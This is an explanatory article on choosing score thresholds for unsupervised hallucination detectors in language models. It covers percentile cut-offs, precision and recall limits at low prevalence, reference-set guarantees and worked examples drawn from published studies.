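# Setting thresholds for unsupervised hallucination detectors by score percentile, and reading ROC curves and chance levels when hallucinations are rare

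## What does an unsupervised hallucination detector produce, and why does it need a threshold?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that their source material does not support. A hallucination detector is a program that gives each model output a numerical score, with higher scores for more suspect outputs. An unsupervised detector computes this score without having learned from examples that people had marked as hallucinations. Before anyone can use the scores to hold back an answer, add a warning or send it to a reviewer, someone has to choose a threshold and flag the outputs that score above it.

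### What counts as a hallucination

The term "hallucination" covers two different faults. In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks for hallucination detection differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) separate factuality, which is agreement with what is known about the world, from faithfulness, which is support from the document or search results the model was given. A summary that states something true but absent from the document fails only on faithfulness, while one that repeats the document's own mistake fails only on factuality. Benchmarks differ in which of these faults they count, and Belikova and Rykov conclude that a reported result always describes a detector and a benchmark together.

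Calculating with thresholds requires each output to be classed as either a hallucination or good, but it doesn't require a full definition of hallucination. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses a language model to label every response as correct, hallucination or abstention (a refusal to answer), then drops the abstentions, which leaves the two classes. It treats hallucinations as the positive class, where "positive" means only that they are what the detector is meant to detect, as in a medical test.

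### Where the score comes from

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), divides detectors by whether they need training. Supervised detectors fit a small model to outputs labelled true or false. Unsupervised detectors use a signal that the language model already produces. They need no labels and tend to generalise better to new subject matter, though they are often less accurate. The division is not strict, since HaloScope, one of the methods in the survey, trains a classifier on labels that it guesses from unlabelled outputs.

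The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to its own words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. The length-normalised log-probability is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities over the L tokens of the answer:

(1/L) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

Dividing by L keeps long answers from looking doubtful just because they are long. For example, if the tokens in a four-token answer had probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, their average natural logarithm is −0.51. This average is near zero for confident answers and far below zero for low-confidence ones, so the detector reverses the sign and reports 0.51, which makes higher scores mean lower confidence.

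A second family of detectors samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital, Paris" count as one, and computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) uses 15 samples per question and the formula −Σ p log₁₀ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If all 15 agree, the score is 0; if all 15 differ, it is log₁₀ 15, or about 1.18. The study tried two cut-offs, 0.6 and 0.3, and discarded the questions that scored above them. Fifteen answers that split evenly into three groups score 0.48, so the 0.3 cut-off discards that question and the 0.6 cut-off keeps it.

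Other detectors look inside the model. The Mahalanobis distance compares h, the list of internal activations for the present input, with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations for a reference set:

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The score is large when the activations lie far from the reference set, after adjusting for how much that set varies in each direction. Related methods use attention, the weights that govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how many baseline standard deviations a graph-based quantity from the model's last layer lies above or below its baseline mean. It then tunes a separate threshold for each subject domain.

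These scores are on different scales. One is an average logarithm, another has a maximum of 1.18, and a third, a squared distance, has no upper limit. None of them is a probability of hallucination, so none has a natural threshold such as 0.5.

### The flagging rule and its four outcomes

The rule is to flag an output if its score exceeds the threshold. Suppose a detector scores 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are hallucinations. The scores of the 9,900 good outputs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hallucinations' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. Hallucinations score higher on average, but the two distributions overlap so heavily that no threshold separates them cleanly.

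With a threshold of 1.645, the detector flags 495 good outputs, because 5% of values in a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lie above 1.645. It also flags about 44% of the hallucinations, because the threshold is only 0.145 above their mean.

| | Hallucinations | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 44 (true positives, TP) | 495 (false positives, FP) | 539 |
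| Not flagged | 56 (false negatives, FN) | 9,405 (true negatives, TN) | 9,461 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five rates describe this table.

| Rate | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall: share of hallucinations flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 44 / 100 = 44% |
| False positive rate (FPR): share of good outputs flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
| Precision: share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations | TP / (TP + FP) | 44 / 539 = 8.2% |
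| Prevalence (π): share of outputs that are hallucinations | (TP + FN) / all | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Flag rate (q): share of outputs flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 539 / 10,000 = 5.4% |

Most confusion about detectors comes from mixing up the denominators. The TPR is a share of the hallucinations and the FPR a share of the good outputs, so neither moves if the mix of the two changes while their score distributions stay put. The flag rate and precision depend on the mix as well:

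q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

precision = π × TPR / q

Of the five quantities, only q can be computed without labels, by counting the flagged outputs. The other four require knowing which outputs are hallucinations.

### Percentiles, and scores that run the other way

A percentile turns a position in a ranking into a threshold. The 95th percentile of a set of scores is the value below which 95% of them lie. If 10,000 outputs are sorted from lowest to highest score, it is a value between the 9,500th and 9,501st scores, which leaves 500 outputs above it. Percentiles work on any scale, so they suit scores that have no common unit. In the invented example, 1.645 is the 95th percentile of the good outputs' scores.

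Many published scores measure confidence rather than suspicion, so low values suggest a hallucination. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), which classifies hallucinations by the kind of score that can catch them, flags an answer when its confidence falls below the threshold. With such a score, flagging the most suspicious 5% of answers means flagging those below the 5th percentile. Multiplying every score by −1 and flagging the top 5% gives the same result. Li and colleagues orient all their detectors so that higher scores indicate more suspicion. For example, when a model rates its own answer as true or false, they use the probability of "false".

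Getting the direction wrong is a serious mistake that can go unnoticed, because the number of flags still looks right. Someone who flagged the invented detector's scores below −1.645 would flag 495 good outputs, as before. The expected number of hallucinations among the flagged outputs would be 0.08, so usually there would be none.

### Choosing a threshold when labels exist

With a validation split of labelled outputs, one can set the threshold by trying every cut-off, computing the rates and keeping the cut-off that scores best on a chosen criterion. One common criterion is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, computes F1 at a threshold picked this way. Another is Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR. A third, which *Entropy Distribution as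 a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes, is the highest TPR that keeps the FPR under a fixed limit.

Chauhan's worked example applies Youden's J to real data. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered 500 trivia questions and got 205 wrong. The detector scored confidence by checking whether repeated answers contradicted one another, and the cut-off that maximised J was 0.754. It flagged 200 answers (40%), of which 142 were hallucinations. That gives a TPR of 69%, an FPR of 20% (58 of the 295 correct answers) and a precision of 71%. These figures are respectable, but they come from a test set in which 41% of the answers were wrong.

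For the invented detector, where 1% are wrong, the three criteria lead to very different places.

| Criterion | Cut-off | Hallucinations flagged | Good outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest TPR − FPR | 0.75 | 77 | 2,244 | 3.3% |
| Highest TPR with FPR at most 5% | 1.645 | 44 | 495 | 8.2% |
| Highest F1 | 2.30 | 21 | 106 | 17% |

Chauhan prefers Youden's J because it does not depend on how common hallucinations are, whereas a threshold tuned for F1 can break down on imbalanced data. J does have this independence, but with the threshold in the first row, a reviewer must read more than 2,300 outputs to find 77 hallucinations. The F1 threshold flags too few outputs and misses 79 of the 100 hallucinations. Both criteria are mathematically valid, but each assumes how serious a missed hallucination is relative to a false alarm, and the user may not share that assumption.

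Even with labels, a threshold performs better on the data used to choose it than on other data. Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, tuned one cut-off for each of four detectors on 100 labelled examples, then applied the same cut-offs to 800 new ones. Each example paired a true statement about a video with a false one, and a detector succeeded only if it accepted the first and rejected the second. All four did worse on the new examples. One detector's success rate fell from 13% to 7.25%, and another's from 38% to 33.13%. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), on anomalies in time series, instead reports each method at the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test data itself. That is a defensible way to compare scores under ideal conditions, but nobody could have chosen those thresholds in advance, because finding them requires the test labels.

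An unsupervised detector in use normally can't have its threshold set this way, because it was chosen for lack of labels. *DQS* (2025), also on time-series anomalies, observes that many supposedly unsupervised methods set their thresholds with labelled data, which technically makes them supervised. *K^4* (2025), on anomalies in computer logs, calls tuning on held-out labels "an unrealistic luxury in real deployments". A threshold expressed as a percentile can also depend on labels, though less visibly. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), on monitoring a research reactor, considers cut-offs between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the errors on normal data, then chooses among them by F1 on labelled cases.

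A small labelled sample is of limited use when hallucinations are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, 500 checked outputs contain about five hallucinations, too few to estimate the TPR precisely. Borrowing a threshold from a benchmark where hallucinations are common creates a different problem. Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) note in *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* that the best threshold depends on the proportion of anomalies, which is unknown in practice. Tuning the invented detector for F1 on a split that was half hallucinations would give a threshold of about 0.46 instead of 2.30, which would flag about 3,200 good outputs among the 10,000.

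### Results without a threshold

Much of the research literature does not set a threshold. Kang and colleagues report that researchers generally prefer measures that need no threshold, because these allow comparison between scores on different scales. The most common is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen good output. It is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Li and colleagues use it as their primary measure and give no precision or recall at any threshold in their main results. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) also uses the AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold.

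AUROC is a sensible measure for ranking detectors. On trivia questions put to Llama-3-8B, Kang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.80 for semantic entropy and 0.52 for a score built from attention, and no cut-off would make the second useful. But AUROC doesn't give the user a cut-off. The invented detector has an AUROC of about 0.86, similar to that of the best method in the same trivia test, which used labelled training data. That AUROC is the same whether the cut-off is 0.75, 1.645 or 2.30, but the number of flagged outputs changes from 2,321 to 539 to 127.

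## What does flagging a fixed percentage of all outputs guarantee?

The simplest rule that needs no labels is to flag a fixed share q of all outputs, such as the 5% with the highest scores. The threshold is then the 95th percentile of scores in a large set of outputs, including both good ones and hallucinations. In the invented example, where 100 of 10,000 outputs are hallucinations, the threshold is 1.68. Of the 500 flagged outputs, about 43 are hallucinations and 457 are good.

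The rule guarantees the 500 flagged outputs but not the 43. A detector that assigned scores at random would also flag 500 outputs, about five of them hallucinations. A manager can therefore know how many outputs reviewers will have to read, but not how many hallucinations the detector will miss. The rule only sets an upper limit on how well the detector can do.

### Upper limits on precision and recall

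Let h be the share of all outputs that are both flagged and hallucinations. It can't be larger than the flag rate q or the prevalence π. Precision is h/q and recall is h/π, so:

precision ≤ π / q

recall ≤ q / π

Where the right-hand side is more than 1, the limit is 100%. A detector reaches both limits only if it flags every hallucination or flags only hallucinations. The table applies these limits to 10,000 outputs with q at 5% and two prevalences. The last three rows show the invented detector, with the two score distributions unchanged.

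| | π = 1% | π = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged outputs | 500 | 500 |
| Highest possible precision | 20% | 100% |
| Highest possible recall | 100% | 50% |
| Threshold for the invented detector | 1.68 | 2.02 |
| Its precision | 43 / 500 = 8.6% | 303 / 500 = 61% |
| Its recall | 43 / 100 = 43% | 303 / 1,000 = 30% |

At a prevalence of 1%, even a perfect detector would raise 400 false alarms, because it must flag 500 outputs and only 100 are hallucinations. At 10%, even a perfect detector would miss 500 hallucinations, because it can flag only 500 of the 1,000. At the same flag rate, the detector in the table has a precision of 8.6% at 1% prevalence and 61% at 10%, so precision measured at one prevalence is a poor guide to precision at another.

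The limits are useful before anyone has built a detector. For example, if a team flags 5% of outputs and wants half of those flags to be correct, at least 2.5% of all outputs must be hallucinations. If hallucinations are rarer than that, no detector can meet the target, and the team has to flag fewer outputs.

Neither column has a matching lower limit, because all 500 flags could fall on good outputs, which would make precision and recall zero. When hallucinations are rare, though, the false positive rate (FPR) has a narrow range. At a prevalence of 1%, between 400 and 500 of the 9,900 good outputs are flagged, so the FPR is between 4.0% and 5.1%. At a prevalence of 10%, it can be anywhere from 0 to 5.6%.

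Dividing the two formulas gives recall = precision × q/π. So if two detectors flag the same share q of the same outputs, the one with higher precision also has higher recall. Comparing detectors at the same flag rate is therefore fair, even when π is unknown.

### Setting the flag rate equal to the prevalence

If the flagged fraction q equals the prevalence π, there are as many flags as hallucinations, so the number of good outputs flagged equals the number of hallucinations missed. Precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, are therefore equal. For the invented detector at a prevalence of 1%, flagging the top 1% puts the threshold at 2.40 and catches about 18 of the 100 hallucinations, so all three measures are about 18%.

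Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, derive this equality and point out that if a results table shows identical precision, recall and F1, the flagged share was almost certainly the true share of anomalies.

Many benchmarks for unsupervised detectors choose the cut-off this way. Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022), in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, name three earlier studies that set it at the percentile matching the share of normal data in the test set. Wu, Han and Yuan (2026) also do this in *VAE-Inf*, on data where one class is very rare. Because most of the methods they compare have no threshold of their own, they flag the same share for every method, equal to the share of rare cases in the dataset. In their credit card data, 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, so they flag the top 0.17%. The test portion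 contains 98 frauds, so their method's F1 of 83.57% means that about 82 of the roughly 98 transactions it flagged were fraudulent.

This procedure uses label information even if the detector never saw a label. Someone had to identify the frauds to know that they make up 0.17% of the transactions. The procedure needs only that one number from the labels, but it can change F1 a lot. A perfect detector has an F1 of 100% if it flags exactly the true 1%. If its user guesses 5% instead, its F1 can't exceed 33%, since 100 correct flags out of 500 give a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%. The invented detector's F1 falls less, from 18% to 14%, because it is too weak to benefit fully from the right flag rate. In use, π has to be estimated or guessed, so most users will have less information than was used to obtain the benchmark F1.

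Other benchmarks make more use of the labels, choosing the threshold that gives the highest F1. Alvarez and colleagues recommend comparing methods at each one's best-F1 threshold, and observe that it is usually close to the percentile matching the true anomaly share. The invented detector fits that pattern. Its F1 is highest at a threshold of 2.30, where it is less than one percentage point above the F1 at 2.40. In *K⁴*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) report the F1, precision and recall of their log anomaly detector at its best-F1 threshold, although they describe the detector as fully unsupervised.

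When a detector flags exactly the true share of anomalies, its F1 also depends heavily on what that share is. Fourure and colleagues showed this with a standard detector on thyroid disease data in which 2.5% of cases are anomalies. They first split the data in the usual way, set the cut-off on the training part, and measured an F1 of 0.446 on the test part. They then moved the training part's anomalies into the test set, which raised the anomaly share there to about 11%, and set the cut-off on that set. The F1 rose to 0.647. Shrinking the test set from 20% to 5% of the data, while keeping all the anomalies in it, raised the share to about a third and the F1 to 0.781. The AUROC stayed at about 0.93 throughout, so the detector had not become better at ranking. The invented detector's F1 also rises with prevalence when it flags exactly the true share, from 18% at a prevalence of 1% to 47% at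 10% and 77% at 50%.

### Recomputing the percentile or freezing the cut-off

"Flag the top 5%" can describe two different rules. A recomputed percentile sorts each new batch of outputs and flags the top 5% of that batch. A frozen cut-off is calculated once, from the top 5% of an initial set, and the resulting score, such as 1.68, is used for every later batch. The two rules flag the same outputs in the initial set but can flag different ones in later batches. The table shows what each rule would do with later batches of 10,000 outputs.

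| Later batch | Recomputed top 5% | Frozen cut-off of 1.68 |
|---|---|---|
| No change (1% hallucinations) | 500 flags, 43 correct | 500 flags, 43 correct |
| Hallucinations rise to 10% | 500 flags, 303 correct | 843 flags, 427 correct |
| Hallucinations disappear | 500 flags, none correct | 462 flags, none correct |
| All scores rise by 0.5, still 1% hallucinations | 500 flags, 43 correct | 1,234 flags, 62 correct |

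If the model gets worse, the recomputed percentile still flags the same share of outputs. Reviewers' workload doesn't increase, even though missed hallucinations rise from 57 to 697. The frozen cut-off keeps its recall of 43% and flags more outputs, so it catches more hallucinations and the operator can see that something has changed. If the model stops hallucinating, the recomputed percentile still sends 500 outputs to review.

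The recomputed percentile does better in the last row, where the frozen cut-off more than doubles the reviewers' work to find 19 more hallucinations. Scores can shift for reasons unrelated to hallucination, for instance when users start asking for longer answers or a new version of the model is less confident about everything. If the shift is the same for all outputs, their order does not change, so the recomputed percentile still flags the same ones.

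An operator who recomputes the percentile for each batch can still notice some changes by recording the resulting threshold. It would rise from 1.68 to 2.02 if hallucinations rose to 10%, and to 2.18 if all scores rose by 0.5. Because both changes raise the threshold, the operator can't tell from the threshold alone which one occurred. An increase in flags under a frozen cut-off is ambiguous in the same way. Someone has to read a sample of the outputs to tell the two causes apart.

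A detector with a frozen cut-off can classify each output as soon as the model produces it, whereas one that recomputes the percentile has to wait for a batch. Recomputing also makes each flag depend on the other outputs in the batch, so an answer with the same score might pass in one batch and be flagged in another.

Some fixed cut-offs were not set by percentile. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* uses entropy limits of 0.6 and 0.3. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) converts a 1-to-5 quality score into a hallucination score and keeps every translation above a fixed threshold, to collect bad translations for training. The flag rate for such a cut-off is unknown until someone applies it to real outputs and counts how many it flags.

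### Ties and sampling error

A percentile can set the flag rate exactly only if the scores near the cut-off are all different. Semantic entropy often produces tied scores because it depends only on the sizes of the answer groups. *HalluScan* divides it by its largest possible value so that scores run from 0 to 1. Five samples allow only seven combinations of group sizes, from one group of five to five groups of one, so the only possible scores are 0, 0.31, 0.42, 0.59, 0.66, 0.83 and 1.

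Suppose that 300 of 10,000 questions score 1 and another 700 score 0.83. The 95th percentile is then 0.83. Flagging scores above 0.83 selects 300 questions (3%), and flagging scores of 0.83 or higher selects 1,000 (10%), so no threshold selects exactly 5%. To flag 500, the user has to choose 200 of the 700 tied questions, either at random or with a second score such as the average log-probability. Sampling more answers per question reduces the problem, since 10 answers can be divided in 42 ways by group size and 15 answers in 176, but all the questions whose answers fall into one group still share a score of 0.

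A cut-off set on one batch of outputs and then frozen flags exactly the chosen fraction q of that batch, but the fraction it flags later can differ because of sampling error. The size of the error depends mainly on how many outputs in the original batch score above the cut-off. For a batch of n outputs, that number is nq, and when q is small the relative error in the future flag rate is about 1/√(nq).

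For example, if q is 0.4%, 40 of 10,000 outputs score above the cut-off. The standard error of that count is about √40, or 6.3, which is 16% of 40. A cut-off meant to flag 0.4% of later outputs could therefore flag 0.34% or 0.46%, and an error twice that size would not be unusual. If q is 5%, 500 of the 10,000 outputs score above the cut-off, and the relative error falls to about 4%. At a flag rate of 0.4%, reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 25,000 outputs. These figures assume that the outputs are independent and that later ones come from the same source. If many outputs answer near-identical questions, the real error is larger.

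### A test on 1.3 million translations

The most detailed study of this rule concerns machine translation and predates current chatbots. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) wanted to study hallucinations at their natural rate. Earlier researchers had often made them more common by corrupting the data or testing on unfamiliar subject matter. Guerreiro and colleagues trained a small German–English translation model on two thirds of a dataset of 5.8 million sentence pairs. They then removed badly matched pairs from the remaining third and had the model translate what was left, about 1.3 million sentences.

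There were too many translations to read them all, so Guerreiro and colleagues used detectors to decide which to read. Earlier studies had reported hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2%, mostly with noisier data or weaker models. The researchers expected a rate near the bottom of that range and flagged approximately the worst-scoring 0.4% of translations for each method, or about 5,000 per method. For each method, they took the 250 worst-scoring translations and a random 250 from its flagged set. Professional translators annotated the 3,415 distinct translations in these samples.

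They judged 2,048 of these translations (60%) to be correct, even though the set was drawn from those that several detectors had scored as most suspicious. Another 1,073 contained ordinary translation errors, and 294 (9%) were hallucinations, meaning that the translation was detached from the source sentence or repeated itself wrongly. In one hallucination, a German sentence about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm was translated as an English sentence about a hotel near the station.

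The sample pools several methods and contains extra translations from the extreme end of each, so the 9% is not the precision of any one detector. The study also doesn't give any method's true recall, because nobody annotated the translations that no method had flagged. But the two limits show that, with 0.4% of translations flagged, at least half of each method's flags would have been wrong if the real hallucination rate had been 0.2%, and each method could have caught at most a fifth of the hallucinations if the rate had been 2%.

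The study clearly shows how much detectors can differ at the same flag rate. Three methods each flagged about 0.4% of the translations. Almost all the translations flagged by the first, an attention-based method, were correct. The second, a quality-estimation model called COMET-QE, mostly flagged bad translations, but few of them were hallucinations. The third, length-normalised log-probability, was the best method that did not need a human reference translation.

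Two of the methods could not use a percentile because they return only yes or no. One looks for phrases repeated more often in the translation than in the source. It flagged 32 of the annotated translations, all correctly, but missed 54 of the 86 hallucinations that consisted of wrongful repetition. Users cannot make it flag more translations because it gives no score on which to set a threshold.

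The study also tested a numeric cut-off from earlier work, which had treated chrF2 scores below 1% as a sign of hallucination when testing models on unfamiliar subject matter. The chrF2 score measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human reference. The cut-off flagged only two of the 1.3 million cleaner translations. Checking the percentile would have shown that the cut-off did not suit these translations, because the score at the worst 0.4% would have been far above 1%.

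For practical use, Guerreiro and colleagues set a fixed cut-off at the 0.4th percentile of scores and flag any translation at or below it, since low scores are bad here. They report very similar results with cut-offs computed from only 10,000 translations. That is plausible despite the 16% sampling error, because the differences between their detectors were much larger.

They advise computing the cut-off on clean data from the subject area where the model will work, because the model performs best on such data. Clean data has well-matched sentence pairs, but the model's translations of it still include hallucinations, so the cut-off is still a percentile of all outputs. Anyone who applies it to messier text should expect to flag more than 0.4% of translations.

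They give only brief advice on choosing the percentile. They say the choice affects the balance between precision and recall, and they recommend "more conservative values" for preventive settings. Since they describe these as settings where high recall is desirable, this presumably means flagging a larger share of outputs. They also suggest combining the flags of several methods to raise recall. This changes the guarantee, because two methods that each flag 0.4% of outputs will together flag between 0.4% and 0.8%, depending on how much their flags overlap.

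A user can accept a higher flag rate and lower precision if a flag triggers an automatic second attempt instead of a human review, because a false alarm then matters less. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations flagged for low log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each, and used COMET-QE to pick the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and nearly all those that had been correct stayed correct.

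### Percentile rules for language models

Few recent papers on language models test the rule directly. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the AUROC without setting a threshold. *RePPL* (2025) reports accuracy at the threshold with the highest G-mean (the geometric mean of the TPR and the share of good outputs left unflagged), and finding that threshold requires labels. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), which studies translation, sets its quality model's thresholds to maximise an F-score on a development set.

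Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) are an exception. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, they use a percentile of all outputs to teach models when to decline a question. They rank training questions by the average log-probability of the model's answer, then fine-tune the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the lowest-confidence fraction and to give its original answer to the rest. This split uses no labels. For comparison, they also train a second version to decline the questions the original model got wrong.

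The researchers tested six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 700 new factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B originally got 44.5% of them wrong. After label-free training, 16.4% of the answers it still gave were wrong, compared with 14.9% for the version trained on labels. The researchers found no statistically detectable difference between the two versions for any of the six models. This does not establish that the versions are equally good, because each was trained only once and tested on only 700 questions.

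The choice of fraction still depended on labels, however. For each model, Asaria and colleagues set it so that the label-free version answered about as many questions as the version trained on labels. That makes the comparison fair, but a user without labels would have to choose the fraction some other way. This choice also led to many refusals. Llama-3.1-8B declined 62% of the questions, although it had originally answered only 44.5% incorrectly. At least 28% of its refusals, or 17.5% of all the questions, therefore replaced correct answers.

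The main weakness they report is confident error. In their failure analysis, 36% of all questions received a wrong answer with confidence too high for the cut-off to catch. This figure must come from a setting with fewer refusals, since no model in the comparison answered more than 38% of the questions. Declining a larger fraction of questions would catch these errors only after the model had declined every question on which it was less confident, including those it would have got right.

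## What changes when the percentile is taken from outputs known to be good?

A user can also collect outputs that are free of hallucinations and take the percentile from their scores alone. 5% of good outputs score above the 95th percentile of good outputs, so this cut-off gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% however common hallucinations are. The flag rate now depends on the prevalence, whereas the top-5% rule always flags 500 of 10,000 outputs. With its cut-off at 1.645, the invented detector flags 500 of 10,000 if there are no hallucinations, 539 if 1% are hallucinations and 892 if 10% are.

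The table shows three percentiles at a prevalence of 1%, with 9,900 good outputs and 100 hallucinations.

| Percentile of good outputs | Cut-off | Good outputs flagged | Hallucinations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 1.645 | 495 | 44 | 8.2% |
| 99th | 2.326 | 99 | 20 | 17% |
| 99.9th | 3.090 | 10 | 6 | 36% |

Moving from the 95th percentile to the 99.9th removes 98% of the false alarms, but also 87% of the correct flags. The user chooses the false positive rate (FPR), but the true positive rate (TPR) stays unknown because the good outputs don't show how hallucinations score.

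### Flagging as a hypothesis test

With this kind of cut-off, deciding whether to flag an output becomes a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output is normal, meaning its score comes from the same distribution as the scores of good outputs. The detector rejects this hypothesis and flags the output if only a small share of good outputs score as high. The FPR is the test's false alarm rate, and the TPR is its power.

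The p-value of an output is the share of good outputs that score at least as high. For the invented detector, a score of 2.5 has a p-value of 0.6%. This differs from the chance that the output is good, which is about 88% at a prevalence of 1% because good outputs are so much more common than hallucinations.

Rejecting the null hypothesis means only that the output is unusual, so the detector can flag a correct answer to an odd question. It can also miss a confident false answer whose score is normal.

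### The rank guarantee

In practice a user has a limited number of good outputs, say n, and sets the cut-off at the k-th largest of their scores. A new good output then exceeds the cut-off with probability at most k/(n + 1), provided that the old and new outputs are exchangeable. Outputs are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, which is true when they are independent and come from the same source.

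To prove this, we rank the new output together with the n old ones. It is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions, and it must land in one of the top k to exceed the k-th largest old score, which has probability k/(n + 1). Ties can only lower this probability, because the rule requires a strictly higher score. The proof doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed, or even the detector to be useful.

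For example, the 10th largest of 999 good scores limits the false alarm probability to 1%, and so does the largest of 99. With fewer than 99 good outputs, no score in the set can guarantee 1%. An equivalent method is to give each new output the p-value

(1 + number of good scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

and flag it if the p-value is at or below the target. If four of 999 good outputs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

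The guarantee holds on average over the reference sets the user might have collected. With one set and a fixed cut-off, the real FPR may be higher or lower than the target. If the cut-off is the largest of 99 scores, the real FPR has a 14% chance of being above 2%. If it is the 10th largest of 999, the standard deviation of the real FPR is about 0.3 percentage points.

With k good outputs above the cut-off, the relative error is roughly 1/√k, the same rule as for a percentile of all outputs. A workable minimum is k = 25, which gives a relative error of about 20%. The last column below shows how many good outputs are needed in total to get 25 above the cut-off.

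| Target FPR | Fewest good outputs for any guarantee | Good outputs needed to have 25 above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | about 500 |
| 1% | 99 | about 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 25,000 |

### Hallucinations in the reference set

Suppose a reference set of 10,000 outputs contains 40 hallucinations (0.4%) that nobody noticed. The user sets the cut-off at the 99th percentile, which leaves 100 outputs above it. If all 40 hallucinations are among those 100, only 60 of the 9,960 good outputs are above the cut-off, so the real FPR is about 0.6% instead of 1%.

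In general, let α be the target FPR, c the share of the reference set that are hallucinations, and t the share of those hallucinations that score above the cut-off. Then:

real FPR = (α − c × t) / (1 − c)

The real FPR is below the target whenever t is larger than α, which is true of any detector that gives hallucinations higher scores on the whole. Contamination therefore normally makes the cut-off too high, so the user gets fewer false alarms than planned but misses more hallucinations.

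The effect is largest for good detectors, because they score nearly all the stray hallucinations above the cut-off. The invented detector is weak, so 0.4% contamination lowers its FPR only from 1% to about 0.93%, and its TPR from 20.4% to 19.6%. With a perfect detector and 2% contamination, a 1% cut-off would fall in the middle of the hallucinations' scores, causing no false alarms but missing half the hallucinations. If nobody removes any hallucinations from the set, the cut-off is a percentile of all outputs.

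### Where the good outputs come from

This rule needs no examples of hallucinations, but someone has to decide which outputs are good. They can ask people to check outputs, compare outputs with known answers, or use a quality filter, which is usually trained on human ratings. A cut-off set in any of these ways is not entirely unsupervised, even though the score may be.

A filter that keeps only the very best outputs causes the opposite problem to contamination. Those outputs tend to score lower than ordinary good ones, which makes the cut-off too low. Suppose the filtered outputs in the invented example have a mean score of −0.3 instead of 0. Their 99th percentile is 2.03, and 2.1% of ordinary good outputs exceed it, more than double the 1% target. The rank guarantee doesn't apply, because outputs selected for being exceptionally good are not exchangeable with the good outputs that arrive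 later.

Checking a random sample and removing the hallucinations avoids this bias. When hallucinations are rare, this is also a better use of labels than estimating the TPR, because at a prevalence of 1% nearly every checked output is good and goes into the reference set.

A reviewer doesn't have to check the whole sample, because outputs below the cut-off affect the percentile only by how many there are. The reviewer can sort 10,000 unlabelled outputs by score and read down from the highest until they have found 100 good ones. The score of the 100th good output is approximately the 99th percentile of good outputs. For the invented detector, the reviewer would read about 120 outputs, including about 20 hallucinations. The FPR would be slightly over 1%, because only 9,900 of the 10,000 outputs are good.

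### A change of domain

Even a large, perfectly clean reference set represents only the kind of output it came from. Suppose users of the invented detector start asking about a less familiar subject, and the scores of good outputs rise by 0.5. The FPR then increases by a larger factor at stricter cut-offs, from 5% to 12.6% at the 95th percentile, from 1% to 3.4% at the 99th, and from 0.1% to 0.48% at the 99.9th.

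In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a program that estimates whether the ideas in a document came from a person or an AI. They set its cut-off for an FPR of 1% on about 80,000 documents labelled as human-written. About 800 of these lie above the cut-off, so the sampling error is only about 4% of the 1% target. Some of the documents may not be human-written, because the labels came from Pangram, a commercial detector.

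The FPR averaged 0.6% across 19 other collections of human writing, which is below the target. It was 0.0% on about 10,000 web pages collected before ChatGPT existed, but 4.8% on a collection called DetectRL-X. A companion detector that reads the original text instead of an outline, with a cut-off set in the same way, had an FPR of 11.3% on DetectRL-X.

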